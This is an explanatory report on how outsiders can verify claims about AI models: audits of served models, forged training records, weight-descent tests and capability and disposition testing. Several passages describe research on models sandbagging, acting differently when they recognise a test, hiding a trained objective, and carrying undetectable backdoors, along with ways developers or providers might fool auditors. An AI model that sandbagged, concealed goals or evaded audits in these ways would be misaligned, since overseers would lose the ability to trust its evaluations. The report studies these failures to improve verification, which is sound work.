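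average *k*(*a*, *a′*) + average *k*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*).

This measure is about zero if both sources run the same model in the same way, and it grows when continuations resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median detection rate (power) for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released.

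The test can flag an honest provider that uses unusual settings or software, and it can miss a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, the test flagged a service that used an 8-bit version of the model for 20% of its answers about as often as it would flag an honest one.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both weaknesses. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is:

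*z* = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The auditor then chooses the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens) that brings the sum of the *z* scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of the shift that affects the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the same procedure on honest answers generated with 16 to 19 different configurations.

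On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, had no power against 10% substitution in the main comparisons once the researchers had calibrated them for the same honest configurations. *API-TAIL* caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The results for endpoints that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B show where it fails:

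| Model that gave 10% of the answers | Detection, short answers with fixed settings | Detection, longer answers with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from its developer | 42% | 0% |

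In the last case, sending 400 prompts did not help, and even 25% substitution raised detection only to 7%. This matters for safety claims because a model and its predecessor can have the same size and a similar writing style but different safeguards.

If few providers cheat, even an audit with a low false-alarm rate can flag many honest endpoints for each dishonest one it catches. Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute models, and an audit catches all of them but also flags 6.9% of the honest ones. More than half of the flagged endpoints would then be honest. Repeating the audit with new prompts would remove most of these false alarms.

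*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. An auditor of a reseller can instead use the developer's official service as the reference. In *KBF* (2026), the auditor generates questions at the edge of the official model's knowledge and keeps those the official model answers consistently, preferring ones that a cheaper model answers differently. The auditor puts the same questions to the reseller. The method detected all 155 substitutions in the main test and raised no false alarms on 16 controls without substitutions. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The method can't test the developer, because the developer's own service is the reference.

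Resellers seem to need checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test based on the model's answers. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers.

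Zhang and colleagues take a failed test to show only that the endpoint does not reproduce the official model, because the difference in scores could have causes other than substitution. They report evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they don't infer that the seller intended to deceive. Passing the test doesn't guarantee anything about later requests, because the seller can change the model at any time.

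### Checks that need the provider's help

A cooperating provider can supply much stronger evidence. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and many systems add random noise to these scores and choose the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise.

Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds a past prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise, and finds the token it would have chosen at each position. If the provider chose token *t* and the verifier would have chosen *v*, the discrepancy is

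(*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₜ + *T* × *g*ₜ),

where *s* is the model's score for the token, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. It is zero if the two tokens are the same, which was true for over 98% of tokens when the provider was honest. The verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens. With this method, 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, 8-bit rounding of the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000.

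The result depends on how much variation the verifier accepts as honest. For one of the three models, when Karvonen and colleagues counted several hardware setups as honest, their standard score failed to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it detected the change.

Token-DiFR has another advantage over audits by outside customers. A dishonest provider might recognize an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. With Token-DiFR, if the provider logs its traffic and commits to the log with a hash, the verifier can later check ordinary conversations drawn from it at random. Customers would have to accept that someone else might process their conversations.

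A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens. But it doesn't show that the model generated the text. A provider could produce an answer with another model, then run the claimed model over it to get a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would save the provider nothing, because it would still pay to run the claimed model. That should deter a company trying to cut costs, but a state that wants to hide a forbidden model may accept the expense.

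Another option is trusted hardware, such as some recent Nvidia chips that can run a program in a protected area and certify which code and weights it loaded. A customer can then compare the certified hash with *h*. In a test by Cai and colleagues, running in the protected area reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer, which rival states may refuse to do. A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting the manufacturer, but it is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, and each new token requires another step.

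### Other copies and variants

None of these methods can rule out that M's developer, or a thief, is running another copy elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult because the verifier has to know everywhere it runs. One approach it describes as promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitor that center closely.

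M's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fit on a small portable drive, and two H100s have enough memory to run the model. With 4-bit weights, one is enough. Accounting for chips can't detect a copy running on so few, though it could help rule out a copy that serves millions of people. M's developer can therefore realistically support only a narrower exclusivity claim, such as "No other copy runs on more than 1,000 chips."

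Baker and colleagues propose an "origin constraint" that would require any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. This would help with undeclared variants, because a variant without a declared history would break the rule regardless of its capabilities. But a developer might invent a history, so the verifier needs to know how far a model's weights limit the training histories that could have produced them.

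### Different data, the same weights

A training program takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one how the weights should change, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch.

Because only the average matters, two different batches can produce nearly the same update. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed how to use this to falsify training records. The paper is about unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain data from a model. Suppose a developer has kept its checkpoints and wants to hide that it trained on a document. For each step that used the document, it samples many batches without it and replaces the batch in the record with the one whose update is closest to the original. The weights don't change. A verifier who repeats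 the step with the forged batch gets nearly the recorded checkpoint and may attribute the difference to rounding.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that certain data was absent from training. In their view, a developer can only offer evidence, open to outside scrutiny, that it carried out a particular procedure.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri made forging about a thousand times more efficient in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023). They produced false records for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data. If the same is true of language models, that would help a verifier who is looking for papers on dangerous pathogens, which are rare in ordinary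 text. But the result may not carry over to M, which is very different from a digit classifier, and a developer with 15 trillion tokens has a great many batches from which to construct a false record.

In the main reply, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. Some of these checkpoints counted as forgeable by the earlier methods, because those methods accepted a small error and Baluta and colleagues accepted none. They also found that small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models.

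A verifier who repeats training steps can demand zero error only with the original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic in many cases, so they measured how much error honest repetition produces. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind current language models. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than honest repetition did. A verifier who tolerates only as much error as honest repetition produces would therefore catch them.

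Better forgeries may be possible but hard to find. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches can give exactly the same update, but most contain impossible data, such as pixels outside the permitted brightness range. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) concludes that batches that work as forgeries are extremely rare in natural data. A forger would therefore have to use unusual examples, which a statistical test might detect.

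This later work favors the verifier, but only one who has the intermediate checkpoints, not just M's final weights, and can repeat the steps between them. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to very large models, because Thudi and colleagues proved that forging becomes more likely to succeed as batches grow, and developers of large language models often use batches of millions of tokens. Somebody should repeat Suliman and colleagues' measurements at that scale.

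### Evidence that data was used

It is also hard to prove that a developer did train on something. Membership inference tests are attempts to do this from the model's behavior. For example, a test may measure how well the model predicts a document, on the assumption that models predict text better if they were trained on it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a test of whether a model was trained on a document is convincing only if its false-alarm rate is known. To measure that rate, an accuser would need versions of the model trained the same way but without the document. Only the developer could make them, at enormous cost. Accusers have instead compared the disputed text with text written after the model's training. But the two sets differ in topics, names and dates, so a test can tell them apart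 even if the model saw neither.

One sound way to test whether a model was trained on a document is to mark the document before publishing it. The author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and includes it in the text. A model that was not trained on the document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting that string better than the other 999. This method can't be used for papers that are already public, and the developer may remove the string when cleaning the data. If a model reproduces long passages verbatim, that is also good evidence that it was trained on them, provided it could not have produced them otherwise.

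These methods can support a claim that the data was used, but not a claim that it wasn't. If M fails to reproduce a pathogen paper, M may still have trained on the paper without memorizing it.

### Whether one model came from another

Weights give much better evidence of descent from another model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began training from separate random weights. Hidden units in the same position in both models usually remain similar if one model started from the other's trained weights, but have no special relation if the models started separately.

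The tester measures the similarity between A and B, then shuffles A's hidden units and measures again, 99 times. If the models are independent, the original order is as likely as each shuffled order to give the highest similarity, so it has a 1% chance of doing so. If it does, the *p*-value is 0.01. Other versions of the test combine evidence from every layer and can reach much smaller *p*-values. The researchers tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture and publicly documented histories, and the tests identified the related pairs.

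The *p*-value is valid whatever data the models trained on. This is a major advantage over comparing the models' outputs, which may be similar because both developers used the same public text. Shuffling also can't provide a *p*-value for output similarity, because it leaves the outputs unchanged.

A developer could try to hide a model's descent by shuffling its units before release. The paper therefore includes a more robust test that first pairs up units that respond in similar ways. But no test of this kind detects distillation, because a student model that starts from its own random weights and trains on the teacher's answers counts as independent, however much it learned from the teacher.

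### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how a careless comparison of weights can mislead. The company Upstage had developed Solar Open 100B, a 102-billion-parameter model, for a government project to build independent Korean models. Upstage described the model as built "from scratch", according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*.

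Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that he had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which scale the signals passing between layers and make up a tiny part of the weights.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is a poor measure here because LayerNorm scales usually start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose the numbers in two unrelated lists vary independently around the same mean *μ*, with standard deviation *σ*. Their cosine similarity is then about

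*μ*² / (*μ*² + *σ*²).

If *σ* is 18% of *μ*, this comes to about 97%, even though the lists share only their mean. Correlation subtracts the mean first, so it would be close to zero for the same lists.

*solar vs glm*, an analysis published under Sionic AI's own name, reports such correlations of about 1.0 for GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, which is unrelated. It concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another, and it recommends established fingerprinting methods that use more of the model.

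Upstage responded with process evidence. On January 2, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, disclosed training logs and checkpoints at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that he called the LayerNorm finding a statistical illusion and asked for an apology. He also said that a developer who builds a model "from scratch" may borrow ideas about architecture but may not reuse another model's trained weights.

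The flaw in the LayerNorm comparison removes the evidence for the accusation, but does not by itself prove that Upstage trained the model from random weights. The checkpoints can help test whether it did. An early checkpoint from a genuine run should predict text badly and show no trace of GLM's weights, and repeating parts of the training should lead from it to the later ones. An independence test on the full weights could check for descent from GLM without relying on Upstage's records. It would not detect training on text generated by GLM, but under Kim's definition such training would not have made the "from scratch" claim false.

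## Property claims: capabilities, dispositions and what testing the weights can show

People who agree on where M's weights came from and which servers run them may still disagree about what M can do or tends to do. A verifier needs more precise definitions of capability and disposition before testing either.

### Defining the two kinds of property

M has a capability if some elicitation within a stated budget reaches a score of *t* on a stated test. Elicitation is the effort people spend on prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. If *E* is the set of all elicitation efforts that fit the budget, then:

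- "M can" means that score(M, *e*) ≥ *t* for at least one *e* in *E*.
- "M cannot" means that score(M, *e*) < *t* for every *e* in *E*.

A claim that M cannot do something includes a budget of effort and access, because these vary from person to person. A customer who reaches M through a website can vary the prompts and upload files. A thief with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune them. "M cannot do this" may therefore be true for the customer and false for the thief, even though both use the same weights.

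A disposition is a pattern of behavior over a stated range of situations. "M is honest" doesn't specify which behavior counts as honest, which situations the claim covers, or how often M may lapse. A testable version would be "When M works on customers' code, it reports a failed test as passed in fewer than one task in 10,000."

As with the claim about novices and weapons, one success shows that a model can do something, but failed attempts don't prove "cannot" or "never", because those words also cover attempts nobody has made. A developer's advertising is therefore easier to verify than its safety claims, since advertising is mostly about what the model can do and safety claims are mostly about what it can't or won't do. Claims about tendencies are in between. A single lapse refutes "never", but estimating how often a model lapses takes many trials.

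### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers give M 3,000 randomly chosen coding tasks and it never misreports a test. If M's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* clean trials give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*.

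If customers give M 10 million similar tasks, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't distinguish these possibilities. If M failed once in a million tasks, the testers would still see no failures 99.7% of the time, and the customers would see about ten. The testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one expected failure in 10 million tasks.

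The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote the 3,000 tasks by varying 30 templates, and M handles every variation of a template the same way, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%.

Misuse is harder to bound, because attackers don't pick their prompts at random. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past M's safeguards can reuse and share it. The failure rate among people who know the prompt could be close to 100%, even if the average over all customers is tiny.

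Testers who can read the model's probabilities can do somewhat better than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when that probability was too small for one to appear in a few tries. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts still depend on real queries resembling the test queries.

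### Six premises between a test and a claim

To get from a clean test record to the claim that M rarely fails in customers' hands, a verifier needs six premises, and each is a bridging assumption of its own:

1. The testers had the right weights, the ones with fingerprint *h*.
2. The system around the weights was the same as in real use.
3. The testers' elicitation was at least as effective as anything users or attackers will manage.
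4. The test cases represented the situations that the claim covers.
5. M did not behave differently because it was under test.
6. Nobody modified M afterwards.

Hash comparisons and audits of the served model can check the premise about the weights, but the surrounding system needs a separate check. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), compared Anthropic's models with OpenAI's on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to a Chinese news report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Part of any gap between the scores may therefore come from the configurations rather than the weights.

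Representative tests are especially hard to design for claims about what people can do with a model's help. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. Testing only the models would have greatly overestimated the help these people got. A test of whether M helps novices should therefore include novices, though its results may not hold once users become more skilled or the software guides them better.

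The premise about later modification can fail soon after the test, for example if someone fine-tunes away the model's safety training. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops holding. For M, a new fingerprint, a new tool or a looser filter could trigger a review.

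### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers' prompts were poor, or that the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones.

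The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Tests based only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on the task was better at recovering hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full performance. But this training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging.

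This distinction matters more for dispositions than for capabilities. To find out whether M tends to deceive its testers, a verifier has to know why the first score was low. A capability claim only requires that some elicitation within the budget reached *t*. A verifier who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore include fine-tuning on the task in the test, which requires access to the weights or the developer's cooperation. Even then, failing to elicit the capability only shows that this particular attempt didn't work. The models in the experiment had also learned from people to underperform, and a model that learned it another way might respond differently to the extra training.

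### Behavior that changes under test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it, but won't necessarily do so.

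*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models behave differently when they think they might be in a test. The researchers trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

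The same problem affects the 2026 models. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's figures from automated alignment audits of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behavior. The scores improved with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so its audit score may be the best because it behaves best, because it is best at recognizing an audit, or both. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

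More tests of the same kind won't fix this. If M recognizes all 3,000 trials as tests, the clean record puts an upper limit on its failure rate in recognizable tests, but not elsewhere. Real conversations, sampled after deployment with customers' privacy protected, would be better evidence, but any harm they reveal will already have occurred.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can hide some backdoors from any tester with realistic computing power. Its two constructions defeat testers with different levels of access.

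A backdoor triggered by a digital signature can be added to any model, and testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will not find it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, and the standard assumption is that forging signatures is infeasible. A tester who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

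The other construction also defeats testers who have the full model and its training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple kinds of model. The main one is random Fourier features, in which the developer passes each input through a layer of random numbers and trains only the step after it. A malicious developer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret pattern, then does the rest of the training honestly. Distinguishing these numbers from properly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. A similar result for small networks with one random layer assumes that a different problem is hard to solve.

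If their cryptographic assumptions hold, these theorems rule out a general procedure that takes any model's weights and efficiently certifies that the model has no backdoor. They don't show that today's language models contain backdoors or that every backdoor is undetectable, and they don't cover a language model's training, which adjusts all the layers. Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, moved closer to current systems by building transformer backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights. Their result is weaker because the defender might still notice that something unusual is there.

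Evidence about the process can help where testing fails. The developer in the random-features construction cheats only when choosing the random numbers. If those numbers had to come from a seed the verifier helped choose, the developer could not give them a secret pattern. Shavit's requirement that training start from reproducible random weights is a check of this kind, though it would leave many other ways to plant a backdoor.

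### An auditing game with known answers

Auditing methods are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows which dispositions the auditors missed. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore built a model with a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained the language model on synthetic documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents. This was evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, rather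 than a list of separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams had three days to look for a model's concerning behavior and its cause. They knew neither the model's objective nor how it was trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, did not.

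The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to get around the model's concealment, and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into many "features", some of which match recognizable concepts. In a follow-up study in which they already knew the answer, Marks and colleagues compared eight auditing techniques. Some gave useful clues without the training data, including searching through the features and using prompts that made the model write in a role other than the assistant's.

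The result suggests that access matters, but there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that the failing team was the one without the weights. The other three teams received the weights and data together, so the game can't show how much each contributed. All four teams examined a model that did have a hidden objective, so the game also doesn't measure how often teams would wrongly report one in a model without it.

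Access to the training data probably made this search easier than it would be in a real audit. The data included documents about the biases that the model exploited, whereas a real model might acquire an unwanted objective from rewards without any document that describes it. A model without such an objective may also have trained on articles about flawed reward models. Auditors who found such articles in M's data would know which behavior to test, but they would still need the tests to show that M had learned it.

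### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle avoid the problem of models behaving differently under test. If auditors could read off everything that M's weights compute, they wouldn't need to rely on its answers. The field is far from that point. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to obtain. The team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

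Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Tools that capture only part of a model's activity can still support positive findings. If a tool suggests that M represents a situation as a test, researchers can alter that part of M's activity and see whether M's behavior changes. Negative findings are weaker because the tool may have missed the relevant activity. Finding no sign of deception inside M is therefore similar to a clean behavioral record, in that it doesn't prove M is never deceptive. It is still useful as a second line of evidence, because examining a model's internals and testing its behavior tend to fail for different reasons.

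### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is much easier to measure than honesty or the ability to help a novice. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

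To measure perplexity, a tester gives a base model a text it has not trained on. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*.

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, so this model's perplexity is 2. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's figures on its own code as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

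#### Getting comparable numbers

Two testers using the same weights, text and procedure should get nearly the same result. Comparing models from different companies takes more care because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.78, and model B splits it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. Both have a total loss of 780, so they predict the text equally well, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop only B. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to any such limit.

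*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by spreading each model's total loss over the same number of tokens. Dividing both totals by 1,000 gives 0.78 for both models. According to *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026), the length of the input and the way testers divide up long texts also matter. A standard would therefore have to specify both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every company.

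#### From perplexity to general capability

Perplexity does carry information about capability. Xia (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found that it predicted models' behavior better than their size or training compute did. Kaplan also considers it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to using it as the basis for a limit, and the figures that 机器之心 reports from his essay show why. The index in this table is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

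| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so their losses can be compared only within each company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore evidence that people can build a capable system from the model, but a high loss isn't evidence that they can't.

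Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability, so the number describes an earlier version of the model than the one customers use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On that reading, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the period came from later stages of training.

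In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the same relationship held at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially since a cap would push companies to put more effort into the later stages.

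Perplexity also differs from accuracy, even for the base model. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 40% on the last. It gets only nine right, but its average loss is 0.10 because it is confident on those nine.

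#### Making a model look weaker

A limit would also give developers a reason to make perplexity look worse. In a deliberately crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter "Z" gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch this but worry about subtler versions. A company might also have a legitimate reason to train for something other than predicting the next token, which would make it hard to say what counts as cheating.

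According to 机器之心, Kaplan worries that a developer would lose almost nothing from this kind of distortion, since customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. But to lower its score on a general capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where mistakes in the rewards can produce misaligned behavior.

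Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. The first check examines the process and the second is elicitation, so a perplexity limit would depend on both kinds of evidence, even though perplexity is easy to compute.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it could slow development, even if it doesn't certify that any model is safe. For verification, perplexity seems more useful as a warning. A new low is a good reason to expect new capabilities and test for them before the model is used more widely, but staying above the limit shouldn't exempt a model from those tests. This is compatible with Pachocki's proposal, which also calls for other measurements and for developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses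 them.

Kaplan would add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. The index would cover the effects of reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture, and would be harder for a developer to distort. But it would still measure only what a model did with a particular amount of elicitation, so even if the score were low, someone with better tools or more time might elicit more capability from the same weights.

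## From the training run to the weights: showing that a declared run produced a given model

M's developer may be able to show that it carried out a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on filtered data, and that customers get answers from the weights with fingerprint *h*. These two facts don't show that the run produced those weights, because the developer could have trained the weights it serves on unfiltered data and carried out the filtered run only for the inspectors.

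The developer offers its training transcript as evidence that the declared run produced the weights. The transcript supports this claim only if it is faithful and unique. It is faithful if training from each declared checkpoint on the declared data leads to the next checkpoint. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced such a record for these weights without doing the declared training.

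A test of faithfulness alone is easy to cheat. M's developer could declare that the finished weights were the random starting point and that the run stopped there. A verifier who re-ran this transcript would find no errors, because it has no training steps to check.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) addresses disputes over model ownership. A thief who copies a model's final weights can claim to have trained them. The real trainer can respond with checkpoints saved during training, and a verifier can re-run the training between some of them. The thief has no checkpoints and would have to forge them. A forgery that takes as much computation as training the model would be pointless, so the scheme only has to withstand forgeries that take less.

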